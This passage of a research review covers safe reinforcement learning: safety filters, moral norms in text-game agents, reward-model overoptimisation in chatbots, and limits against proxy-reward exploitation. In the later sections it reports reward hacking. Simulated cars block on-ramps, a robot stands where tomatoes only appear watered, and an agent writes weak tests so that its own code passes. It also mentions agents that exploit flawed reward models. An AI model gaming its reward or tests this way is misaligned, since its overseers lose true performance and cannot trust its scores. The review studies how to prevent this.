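S2C won 76.5% of its games and avoided violations in 90.0%. Because a violation loses the game, the win rate partly measures safety, and some of S2C's lead over the unfiltered robots must come from avoiding violations. But three of the four baselines were about as safe as S2C once they had the filter, and they still won only 45% to 54% of their games. Most of S2C's advantage over these three must therefore come from training with the filter. Wu and colleagues observed that feints and sudden stops appeared earlier in S2C's training, and suggest that the filter steadied the robot while it experimented.

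S2C was also hard to exploit. The strongest opponent in the pool had a win rate against S2C only 11 percentage points above its loss rate, compared with 54 to 75 points for the strongest opponents of the other methods. But no opponent was trained specifically to beat the finished S2C robot, and one that was might do better. The equilibrium theorem also doesn't strictly apply, because the learned filter let through a violation in one game in ten. Wu and colleagues list guarantees for imperfect filters as an open problem.

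A real robot then played an attack-and-defence version against a person, with ten trials in each role. The S2C robot scored in seven of its attacks and the next best robot in five. This is a small difference for so few trials. The CPO robot committed no violations in defence, but it never stopped the person from scoring.

The game is a poor test of how much a safety filter lowers the best score an agent can reach. Its rules make unsafe play almost worthless, so the best policy overall is probably close to the best safe one. Measuring the filter's effect on the best score requires a task in which an agent can break the safety limits and still collect the reward.

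### Filters that block too much

In Zhang and colleagues' cart task, staying safe lowers the best score an agent can reach. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the nearer of two targets, at −2 and 2, which are both off the track. The best the agent can safely do is wait at one end of the track and lose 1 point per step, while an agent that left the track could reach a target and then lose nothing.

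The same cart shows the price of caution. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, a formula that limits how quickly an agent may use up its safety margin. In its simplest form, which Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use to keep a robot away from obstacles, the rule is

speed towards the hazard ≤ α × distance to the hazard

where the designer chooses α. This version treats the robot as if it could change its speed instantly, so it ignores the limit on braking. At a distance of 0.5 from the end of the track, the cart's brakes can cope with a speed of 1. A filter with α = 0.5 allows only 0.25. A filter with α = 3 allows 1.5, and the cart would then need 1.125 to stop.

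| Cart controller | Return | Safe runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best safe controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| Trained through a filter with the true dynamics | −219.40 | 100% |
| Trained through a filter with α = 0.5 | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Trained through a filter with α = 3 | −187.46 | 0% |

With the cautious filter, the agent scored about 22 points lower than it could have safely. With the loose filter, it scored about 32 points higher than the best safe controller, but it left the track on every run. Requiring safety therefore lowers the best possible score by at least that much, and probably more, since the agent with the loose filter was not necessarily the best unsafe one.

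Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk at a commanded velocity while keeping every part of its body out of protected areas, which represented people. They added barrier filters with different values of α to one walking policy trained without a filter, and ran each version 4,096 times.

| Filter on the walking policy | Safe runs | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
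| None | 80.37% | 2428 |
| α = 5 | 94.80% | 2373 |
| α = 1 | 99.71% | 2362 |
| α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2182 |
| α = 0 | 99.95% | 2094 |

With α = 0, the strictest setting of the barrier filter, the robot may never move closer to a protected area. Raising α to 0.1 gained 88 points with no measurable loss of safety. Raising it to 1 gained 268 points, but unsafe runs rose from 2 to about 12. So most of the 334 points lost under the strictest filter were lost because it was so cautious. With FAITH's own filter, which it learns from experience, the robot scored 2365 and 99.95% of runs were safe. But FAITH's policy had also trained through its filter, so its lead over the strictest barrier filter doesn't come only from being more permissive.

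Magliano and colleagues tested a change that brings a filter closer to the second condition for perfection. The original safety layer, ATACOM, scales down movements near a limit, including movements away from it, so an arm that has come too close to the table has trouble backing away. Their directional version does not alter movements away from the limit. Over 15 training runs per task, agents using it learned faster than agents using the original and generally performed better by the end. In the full air-hockey task, the arm scored more often and hit the puck harder. The faster motion also caused small violations, because the layer's model of the arm left out the motor torques.

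Designers often accept a more cautious filter so that they can prove it is safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) start from a region where a simple backup controller can provably keep the system indefinitely. They point out that the true set of safe states may be much larger, since the proof relies on simplified shapes and a linear controller. Their shield therefore lets the agent leave the region as long as the backup controller is very likely to bring it back within a fixed number of steps.

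Filters that learn what to block can also be too restrictive. The method in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) generalises from bad experiences to similar situations that the agent has not yet tried. It produced the highest reward on most of the benchmarks but the worst controllers on two, GridWorld and Sidewalk, probably because it also blocked useful exploration. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing one term from the filter's training objective made the filter more restrictive, though it still worked. The agent then performed worse at its task of moving a cart to a target while balancing a pole.

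### Removing the filter after training

The theorem's guarantee covers the policy and the filter together. An agent that learns to steer straight at an obstacle and rely on the filter to turn it away can score as well as one that learns to steer around the obstacle, but it will crash if someone removes the filter. Designers may still want to remove the filter, because it uses computing power and needs accurate estimates of the robot's position, which real sensors don't always provide.

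Yang and colleagues measured the effect in a simple simulation where a disc must reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained one agent with a filter, one with a safety penalty, one with both and one with neither, and tested them in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with no filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
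| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When its filter was removed, the agent that had trained with only the filter did worse than the agent with no safety training. The latter could learn from its crashes during training, each of which lost it 1 point.

The penalty subtracts points when the agent proposes an action that the filter would have to correct. With the settings Yang and colleagues used, a proposal that differs from the corrected velocity by 0.5 loses at least 63 points, while a step towards the goal gains at most 20 for progress. Relying on the filter therefore reduces the agent's reward, so the agent learns to propose safe actions itself.

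Most of the safety that remained after the filter was removed seems to come from the penalty. The gap between 92.7% and 91.9% is smaller than the expected sampling error for 1,000 layouts. Training with the filter as well made a clearer difference when random disturbances were added to the motion. The agent trained with both the filter and the penalty then succeeded in 91.7% of layouts without its filter, compared with 87.6% for the agent trained with only the penalty.

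Adding the filter only after training, the opposite mismatch, also lowers scores, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had observed. In Wu and colleagues' attack-and-defence game, adding the filter for play cut the win rate of the robot trained by ending episodes from 68.1% to 46.0%. It did not make the robot safer either, as the share of games without a violation went from 69.7% to 69.1%. Zhang and colleagues tested the same mismatch on the Circle task, where their agent earned 19.20 when it trained through the filter and 8.96 when it did not. A new policy trained through the finished filter earned 18.46, so the filter itself did not cause the low score.

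### When the reward lies beyond the limit

Even a perfect safety filter that is always on keeps an agent from earning any reward that requires unsafe actions. That is why Magliano and colleagues' unconstrained agent, which used the standard algorithm SAC, outscored the agent with their directional layer in the drone-tracking task and in one version of planar air hockey.

The drone follows a target along a figure of eight, with a large cylinder in the middle of the space. It must also stay within set boundaries and not spin too fast. A figure of eight crosses itself in the middle, so the target probably passes through or very near the cylinder, and a drone that ignores the limits can stay closer to the target. In the air-hockey task, which uses a flat three-jointed arm, breaking the limits raised the score when the agent controlled the arm's acceleration, but the best policy appeared to be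 safe when it controlled the velocity. How much safety lowers the best score can therefore depend on how the agent controls the robot, even in the same game. The loss was apparently small in both tasks, since Magliano and colleagues describe the safe agent's final performance as similar.

Zhang and colleagues' humanoid lost more return when they pushed it near a protected area that stood for people. With the FAITH filter, it stayed clear of the area in 85% of runs, compared with 22% without a filter, but its return fell from 123 to 80. The robot had learned to fall away from the area when it could not both keep its balance and stay clear, because falling loses reward but doesn't count as a violation.

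Cost limits create the same conflict. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) compared constrained algorithms with ordinary PPO on six Safety Gymnasium tasks. Unconstrained PPO generally earned the most reward but exceeded the cost limit "by a huge margin". On two tasks in which the robot pushes an object, the paper's own constrained method matched or beat PPO. That method learns to imitate its good runs and avoid its bad ones, but it starts from a policy already trained for millions of steps, which may account for some of the gain.

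*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark with eight environments at three levels, also includes unconstrained PPO as a rough guide to the return an agent can get by ignoring safety. PPO met the cost limit in two environments at the first level, one at the second and none at the third. In two of these three cases, it also had the highest reward of any algorithm that met the limit, so the constrained algorithms lost reward unnecessarily in those two.

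An unconstrained agent's lead over a constrained one is only a rough measure of how much the constraint lowers the best possible score, because the constrained agent may have learned less well. In Hoang and colleagues' experiments, the imitation method scored higher than PPO-Lagrangian under the same cost limit, so part of PPO-Lagrangian's shortfall came from learning less well. On a task in which a simple robot moves to a goal, the algorithm in *KFCPO* (2025) scored 125% higher than PPO-Lagrangian while both stayed within the limit. CPO scored higher still, but its average cost of 28.05 exceeded the limit, while KFCPO's was 21.46. Comparing only CPO and PPO-Lagrangian would greatly overestimate how much the limit lowers the score.

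## When do moral and social norms help an agent find its goal?

The filters in the robot tasks block movements that lead to a crash. In a text adventure, where the player reads about a scene and types commands, the harm is more often social, such as stealing, trespassing or killing. Moral norms can steer an agent away from these actions, and some researchers have reported that an agent with norms also gets further in the game.

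Norms could plausibly help an agent find its goal in a text game because the game allows so many commands. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, estimate that Zork1, an adventure of average difficulty, allows about 10¹⁴ possible commands at each step. Almost all of them are useless, and pruning useless actions speeds up learning, as it did in the corridor. A language model that has learned what people normally do can suggest a short list of sensible commands. The same model might steer an agent away from both useless actions, such as eating a letterbox, and norm violations, such as burgling a house, because people rarely do either.

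But knowing what is sensible and knowing what is decent may not help equally. Suppose an agent picks at random from a list of candidate commands. Let b be the share of the list that the norms forbid, p the chance that a permitted command is useful, and q the chance that a forbidden one is. The agent picks a useful command with probability (1 − b)p + bq without the norms and p with them, so the norms change its chances by

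b(p − q)

The norms help if forbidden commands are useful less often than permitted ones, and hurt if they are useful more often. If forbidden commands merely waste a turn, removing them saves at most the fraction b of the agent's steps, though the gain can be larger if those commands end the game. The possible loss has no such limit, because the norms might forbid the only command that leads toward the goal. A rule against nonsense removes nearly all of the 10¹⁴ commands, but a rule against harm may remove very few from a list that a language model has already cleaned up.

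### An artificial conscience for adventure games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 25 adventure games by Infocom, a leading games company of the 1980s. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelled each morally relevant event as good or bad, for the player or for others, with a severity from 1 to 3. The labels are meant for evaluation, so an agent has to get its moral knowledge elsewhere.

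The task reward is the game's own score. Each agent starts episodes at five different places along an expert's solution, because agents that always start at the beginning get stuck before they see much of the game. Completion is the percentage of the remaining points that the agent earns, and immorality is the total severity of the harm it does to others in an episode.

The baseline agent, CALM, has no moral model. A language model trained on transcripts of people playing other games suggests commands, and a second network chooses among them using Q-values, which are estimates of the total reward that will follow each command. Hendrycks and colleagues added a moral model by policy shaping, which changes how the agent ranks commands but not its reward. Their agent, CMPS, uses another language model, trained on everyday moral judgements, to score the immorality of each suggested command. If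 the score is above a threshold, CMPS subtracts 10 from the command's Q-value, which in practice bans it.

| Agent | Completion | Immorality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice among CALM's suggestions | 0.88% | 2.75 |
| CALM, no moral model | 3.68% | 3.13 |
| CMPS | 3.64% | 1.90 |
| CMPS with the exact labels | 3.52% | 0.13 |
| CMPS with a model of pleasantness | 3.96% | 2.44 |
| CMPS with unthresholded moral scores | 3.08% | 2.42 |

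CMPS reduced immorality by 39% with almost no change in completion. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its table.) When the researchers replaced the moral model with the exact labels, nearly all the immorality disappeared and completion fell slightly further.

Only one version completed clearly more than CALM. It used a model to estimate how pleasant a situation is and blocked the commands with the lowest scores. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain the gain. Blocking those commands may have helped the player avoid injury and stay in the game, but this is a guess about a difference of 0.28 percentage points.

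Errors in the moral model reduced task completion more than the norms themselves did. Without the threshold, every command lost value in proportion to the model's noisy score, and completion fell to 3.08%. The model answered only 63.4% of the questions correctly on a hard test of commonsense morality, so much of that noise was unrelated to harm.

The formula suggests why the other differences are so small. The random agent's immorality was 2.75 per episode, and each harmful act adds at least 1. If episodes run to their limit of 100 actions, at most about 3% of the commands it picks harm others, so removing those commands can't save many steps.

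Those few commands also seem to be more useful than the rest. In the expert solutions, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral. In Zork1, for example, the player earns points after breaking into a house. The comparison is rough, because many of the random agent's commands have no effect and some episodes end early. Still, it suggests that p − q is negative in these games, which fits the slight fall in completion as the agents complied more.

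The effect varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. With the exact labels, completion fell from 5.32% to 2.57% in Zork I and rose from 12.19% to 15.47% in Zork III.

### Putting the norms into the training data

Ammanabrolu and colleagues reported a gain on the same benchmark with an agent called GALAD. Its moral model is Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter language model trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Running Delphi at every step of a game would take too much computing power, so GALAD applies it beforehand to the training data for a model about a hundredth of Delphi's size that suggests commands.

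Each training example pairs a scene with a command that a player gave there. The weight of an example in training is proportional to

1 − P(bad)

where P(bad) is the probability that Delphi assigns to the command being bad in that scene. If Delphi is 90% sure that robbing a shopkeeper is bad, that example counts a tenth as much as a harmless one. The trained model then tends not to suggest robbery. A second network chooses among the suggestions using the game score alone, and no rule forbids anything during play.

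The examples came from two datasets, but CALM and CMPS had used only one of them. To make the comparison fairer, Ammanabrolu and colleagues also tested CMPS+, which is CMPS with both datasets.

| Agent | Moral signal | Datasets | Completion | Harmfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CALM | none | one | 3.48% | 2.35 |
| CMPS | ban during play | one | 3.39% | 1.48 |
| CMPS+ | ban during play | both | 3.62% | 2.16 |
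| GALAD | weighted training data | both | 3.76% | 1.26 |

These harmfulness figures do not account for severity and include harm to the player, so they cannot be compared with the immorality scores above. CALM's average completion is lower than before because this table includes the game Suspended instead of Sherlock.

The paper's abstract reports a 4% improvement in task performance. That is the relative difference between 3.62% and 3.76%, or 0.14 percentage points of game score, which is about half a point in a game worth 350 points. The reported 25% reduction in harm refers to harm per percentage point of completion, which fell from 0.44 for CMPS to 0.33 for GALAD. Harmfulness itself fell by 15%.

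GALAD's average gain in completion over CMPS+ is small, at 0.14 points, and uneven. GALAD beat CMPS+ in 12 games, lost in 12 and tied in one. Moonmist alone accounts for about four-fifths of the net gain, and without it the average difference shrinks to 0.03 points. In six other games, the completion figures for CMPS+ match CALM's to two decimal places, although the harmfulness figures differ. Separate training runs would be unlikely to produce so many exact matches, so some of these figures may be copying errors. Such an error could change which agent has the higher average completion.

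The gain might come entirely from the extra data rather than the norms. The second dataset tripled the number of examples, from about 224,000 to 687,000, and it came from programs that already played perfectly. Adding it to CMPS raised completion by 0.23 points, more than GALAD's lead over CMPS+.

The study has no agent with both datasets and no moral signal, which would settle the question. CMPS+ comes closest, but it kept the ban on immoral commands, which may have lowered its completion rate. CMPS completed 0.09 points less than CALM, and adding a similar ban to GALAD lowered its completion by 0.22 points. If removing the ban from CMPS+ raised its completion by similar amounts, an agent with both datasets and no norms would complete about 3.7% or 3.8%, the same as GALAD.

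### Inverted norms and exact labels

Ammanabrolu and colleagues also tested variants of GALAD, including one that reverses the weighting so that the suggestion model learns mostly from commands that Delphi classifies as bad.

| Version of GALAD | Completion | Harmfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.76% | 1.26 |
| With policy shaping by a smaller moral model | 3.54% | 1.33 |
| With policy shaping by the exact harm labels | 3.52% | 0.45 |
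| With inverted norms | 3.49% | 2.20 |
| With reward shaping | 2.45% | 1.53 |

They conclude from the inverted agent's lower score that acting well is sometimes necessary to make progress. As evidence, they write that this agent did worse than GALAD, GALAD with policy shaping, CMPS and CMPS+ on every metric. But in their table, CMPS completed 3.39%, less than the inverted agent's 3.49%. The inverted agent also completed as much as CALM, although it had three times the data.

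The inverted agent isn't a very good test of immorality either. It did slightly less harm than CALM, which had no moral training (2.20 against 2.35). Most commands in an adventure game are harmless, such as "go north", and a model that learns mainly from bad commands gets little practice in suggesting harmless ones. The inverted agent's lower completion may therefore reflect poorer knowledge of ordinary play. To be informative, an inverted control would have to reverse the norms without changing anything else.

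The exact labels provide a cleaner comparison. Replacing the smaller moral model with them cut harmfulness by two-thirds, while completion stayed practically the same (3.54% and 3.52%). If avoiding harm helped the agent find its goal, avoiding it more reliably should have raised completion. At this level of play, doing less harm didn't help the agent finish and barely hindered it.

In Ammanabrolu and colleagues' experiments, reward shaping, here a penalty for acts that look immoral, lowered completion by about a third. They argue that the agent has to solve two conflicting problems at once, which makes training noisier. But in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, an agent with reward shaping completed exactly as much as CALM. Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted a flat 0.5 for each flagged act, while Ammanabrolu and colleagues scaled their penalty by a weight of 10. A large penalty from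 an unreliable judge could easily outweigh the few points an agent earns in these games.

Another agent, MorAL, learns from its own past runs with an added moral objective, and chooses actions by combining a task policy with a moral policy. Shi, Fang and colleagues report in *Stay Moral and Explore* that it improved task performance on Jiminy Cricket while behaving less immorally than other value-aligned agents. Because those other agents also had moral constraints, the result can't establish that an agent performs better with norms than without them.

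### When helping others costs points

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues built three small text worlds, each with a different relationship between good behaviour and reward. Their normative prior is a classifier trained on *Goofus and Gallant*, a children's comic strip about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one.

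In Playground World, the player gets ready for a team game and can help or annoy teammates along the way, but doing either earns no reward. In Superhero World, the player can stop a bank robbery violently or by a longer, more peaceful route. Every agent, with or without the prior, reached the maximum reward in both worlds.

Clerk World puts the player in a post office, where the task is to find and stamp forms. Each time the player helps someone, one form loses its reward. The agent without norms scored highest. The agent with policy shaping helped people regularly and earned about 40% of the best observed score. Two other agents, which received the norms as a change to their reward, learned to help almost nobody, probably because the change was too small to make up for the reward lost by helping.

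The norms had little chance to raise the reward in any of these worlds, because the agents chose from a list of valid commands that left no nonsensical ones to remove. The classifier also mistakenly rated walking in each of the four directions as slightly more improper than proper, on average. In Clerk World, the policy-shaped agent may therefore have lost some of its points because it was less likely to walk to the forms, and not only because it stopped to help.

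A conscience can also lower an agent's reward by judging each command on its own. Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ethics in Action* that a minor wrong sometimes leads to more reward and less harm later, as when a driver breaks a traffic rule to avoid an accident. CMPS would block that first step. Their alternative estimates the harm that will follow from an action and adjusts the penalty λ during training, as many CMDP algorithms do. They present the result as a trade-off between moral behaviour and game score.

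### Games that reward harm

The conflict is much sharper in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a set of 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of choices at each point in a story. The games come with labels for deception, killing, stealing, power-seeking and other behaviour. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (November 2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues trained an agent on each of ten games to earn as many points as possible. They then steered the trained agents with classifiers that predict whether a choice involves a particular kind of violation.

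The steered agent mixes two sets of probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a)

P_agent comes from the trained agent, and P_classifier favours the choices least likely to involve the violation. When α = 0, the agent pursues only points, and when α = 1, the classifier alone determines its choices. Mujtaba and colleagues steered against one kind of behaviour at a time and averaged the results. They also tested an agent that had a conscience like the one in CMPS throughout training.

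| Agent | Points (% of those available) | Violations (random play = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 11.98 | 100 |
| Trained for points alone | 29.67 | 162.05 |
| The same agent, steered with α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 |
| The same agent, steered with α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.65 | 105.70 |

In MACHIAVELLI, learning to earn points raised violations to 62% above the random level. In Jiminy Cricket, CALM's immorality was only 14% above the random agent's. The two measures differ, but the contrast suggests that harm is much more closely linked to scoring in MACHIAVELLI than in Jiminy Cricket.

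The agent with α = 1 ignored points and chose the option it judged least objectionable. It scored the same as random choice, so norms alone gave it no useful guidance toward the goal. This is a weak test, however, because steering against one kind of violation barely reduced total violations.

With α = 0.5, the steered agent's violations fell to the level of random play, but it lost nearly half its points. The agent trained with a conscience avoided most of that loss, giving up just 2 of the plain agent's 29.67 points with only slightly more violations than the steered agent. It had learned to earn points within its restrictions, whereas the steered agent had learned without them, and a classifier was then given half the weight in each of its decisions. Robots lost reward in the same way when engineers added a safety filter only after training. Neither agent with norms outscored the plain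 agent.

### Harm on the way to the goal

Moral and social norms help an agent find its goal when harmful acts are less common among the actions that lead to reward than among the actions the agent would otherwise try. They hinder it when harmful acts are more common among the actions that lead to reward, as they seem to be in both sets of games. The potential benefit is largest for an agent that wastes many moves on pointless harm and small for one that already knows which moves are sensible.

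Today's language models are in the second position. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had them play 25 Infocom adventures for up to 500 steps, without training them on the games. The best model, GPT-5, made 37.8% progress without hints. This isn't directly comparable with GALAD's 3.76%, because Phan and colleagues measured progress by story milestones. They consider the games' own scores a weak proxy for progress, since many points reward exploration or replaying a game. That is another reason to give little weight to a difference of 0.14 points.

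Stronger players also get further into the parts of a story where harm may help them progress, but much of the harm they did was unnecessary. Without hints, Grok 4 and o3 both made about 31% progress, yet Grok 4's harm score was 30.4 and o3's was 18.7. When the models received the games' official hint booklets, o3's progress nearly doubled to 60.4% and its harm score fell slightly to 17.2. A conscience could remove some of this harm without slowing the models down, but it could hardly speed them up. A harm score of about 17 over 500 steps means that at most 3% or 4% of the commands were harmful, so a model that replaced them all with harmless ones would play almost the same game.

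## Can a constraint protect an agent from a flawed reward?

An engineer who wants shorter commutes might train self-driving cars to maximise the average speed of traffic, because speed is easy to measure and usually goes with shorter journeys. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulation in which cars trained this way learned to block the on-ramps of a motorway. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the drivers on the ramps stopped moving.

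Average speed is a proxy reward, a measurable score that only approximates what the designers want. The true score measures how well the agent meets their actual goal, which here is shorter journeys. Limiting how hard the agent pursues the proxy reward can raise the true score while lowering the proxy reward.

If the reward is accurate, a constraint's advantage tends to fade as training goes on. The advantage can grow if the reward is flawed, because an unconstrained agent can fall further behind in true score the longer it trains.

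### A score that rises and then falls

Chatbots usually learn from a proxy for human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The chatbot then trains to earn high scores from the reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far answers can be optimised against a flawed reward model before they get worse. Their models belonged to the GPT-3 generation, so the work is now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers still use its design. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the large model's judgements. They then optimised answers against a small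 model and checked the results with the large one.

One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. As n grows, the chosen answers look less like the chatbot's usual ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this change:

KL = E[ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

Here y is an answer from the new policy, π(y) is the new policy's probability of giving it, and π₀(y) is the starting model's. If a model used to choose between two answers with equal probability and now always gives the first, the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) is 2 and the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

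Gao and colleagues found that the true score under best-of-n sampling followed a simple curve:

true score = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a sets how quickly the score rises at first, and b sets how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. By d = 8 it has fallen to 1.6, although the reward model's own score is still rising. A rule that stops the optimisation at d = 5 would therefore gain 0.9 points of true score and lose some of the measured score.

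These constants are only illustrative. The experiments went up to n = 60,000, or a d of about 3.2, and reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per question. Reinforcement learning changes a model much further with far less effort. The true score also rose and then fell with reinforcement learning, along a slightly different curve.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Random errors in the reward model would normally only make the true score rise more slowly than the proxy, because they waste some of the optimisation.

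A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the true score at a given distance from that point was the same with and without the penalty. The penalty only made the score level off sooner. In these experiments, then, the benefit came from limiting how far the model moved, and stopping training early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

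Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences. Penalising long answers changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model, but it didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

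### How tight the limit should be

The best place to stop depends on how good the proxy is. In the table below, the second proxy is better, with b = 0.05 instead of 0.1.

| Distance d | True score, b = 0.1 | True score, b = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 |

With the worse proxy, stopping at d = 2 is as bad as going on to d = 8. Stopping at d = 5 instead of d = 8 gains 0.9 points with the worse proxy but loses 1.05 points with the better one. Gao and colleagues found that b shrank as reward models grew, so a limit that suits one reward model may be too tight for a larger one.

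Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit should change with the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the largest possible gain in true score is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M)

where K is the limit on the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons that the reward model learned from. Once K exceeds log M, a looser limit can't add anything, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to pick out better answers. It only gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If K is well below log M, the limit leaves some of the available gain unused.

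Under this formula, the safe distance grows very slowly with the amount of data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6. This roughly doubles the useful KL limit and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over this range, using a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The square root of log M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true score. But they found each best score by consulting the judge, and designers often can't consult theirs so freely.

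A limit can also apply to the proxy scores themselves. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. The true score was an average of other measures of language quality and variety. As either proxy rose, the true score rose and then fell, and Moskovitz and colleagues used the turning points to set a target for each proxy.

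The standard method, PPO with a KL penalty, maximised a fixed mix of the two proxies. The most successful new method kept the model as close as possible to its starting point while making both proxies hit their targets. A second version required the proxies to reach their targets but let them exceed them. Over five training runs each, both versions earned higher true scores than PPO. The second scored slightly lower than the first, perhaps because its intent score kept rising past the target.

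The comparison was reasonably fair, because Moskovitz and colleagues spent ten preliminary runs finding the best mix for PPO, as many as they spent finding the targets. The KL penalty already limited PPO, so the gain came from a better-placed limit.

Setting the targets 10% too low made the model improve faster at first but level off at a lower true score, and setting them 10% too high led to over-optimisation. A version that maximised both proxies under the constraint that neither exceed its target did worse than the two successful versions, and Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. All of these methods need some access to the true score to find the targets. With that access, designers could instead stop training when the true score starts to fall, although one stopping time can't suit two proxies that go wrong at different points.

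### Limiting where the agent goes

Unlike a chatbot that gives a single answer, an agent that acts over many steps can stay close to its usual actions at each step and still end up in a very different situation. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, an agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. If the agent gives slightly less than usual each time, the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

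Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the agent's occupancy measure, which records how often it visits each state and takes each action there. They compare it with that of a base policy, a sensible starting policy such as a model of ordinary human driving. They count a case as reward hacking if optimising the proxy leaves the agent with a lower true score than the base policy. The agent maximises

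proxy return − λ√χ²

where χ² (chi-squared) is a measure of difference that rises steeply when the agent spends time in situations the base policy hardly ever reached. The blocked on-ramps are one such situation, since human drivers rarely stop there indefinitely.

They tested this in the traffic and insulin simulations, a pandemic simulation in which the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid, the proxy also rewarded the robot for standing in a spot from which all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. A fifth test used a chatbot, for which limits on actions and limits on states are equivalent. The table gives the median true score over five training runs, with traffic and insulin scores in thousands. Higher scores are better.

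| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | Proxy, actions limited | Proxy, states and actions limited | Trained on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as for actions | not tested |

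Laidlaw and colleagues found that training with no limit made the agent worse than the base policy in all five tasks. Limiting both states and actions made the agent better than the base policy wherever they applied it, but limiting actions alone failed in the pandemic and insulin tasks. They also prove that almost no limit on actions alone can guarantee a gain in true score, so even a strict limit can fail to prevent the behavior that the proxy wrongly rewards.

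In the traffic and insulin tasks, agents with limits on their states and actions closed 84% and 86% of the performance gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, they closed only 11%. The limit may have kept them too close to a mediocre base policy, or training on the proxy reward may have offered little further improvement.

The results probably flatter the method, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several values of λ and reported the one with the best true score. Their theory does suggest a value to use without such a search:

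λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy and r is its correlation with the true reward. The penalty weight is 0.87σ for a correlation of 0.5, 0.44σ for 0.9 and 0.14σ for 0.99, so the agent needs less restraint as the proxy improves. Designers would still need a sample of true scores to estimate r.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Some exploits need preparation. An agent that writes its own tests and then writes code to pass them can make the tests easy to pass by choosing weak ones. For example, if the code is meant to check whether a number is prime, the agent could test only 4, 6, 8 and 9, and a program that always answers "no" would pass.

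*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes the incentive to prepare such exploits. An ordinary agent learns to choose actions that lead to high rewards later. Under MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), training credits each action only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future. The agent can still follow long plans if the overseer approves of each step, but it gains nothing from a plan whose payoff only becomes visible later.

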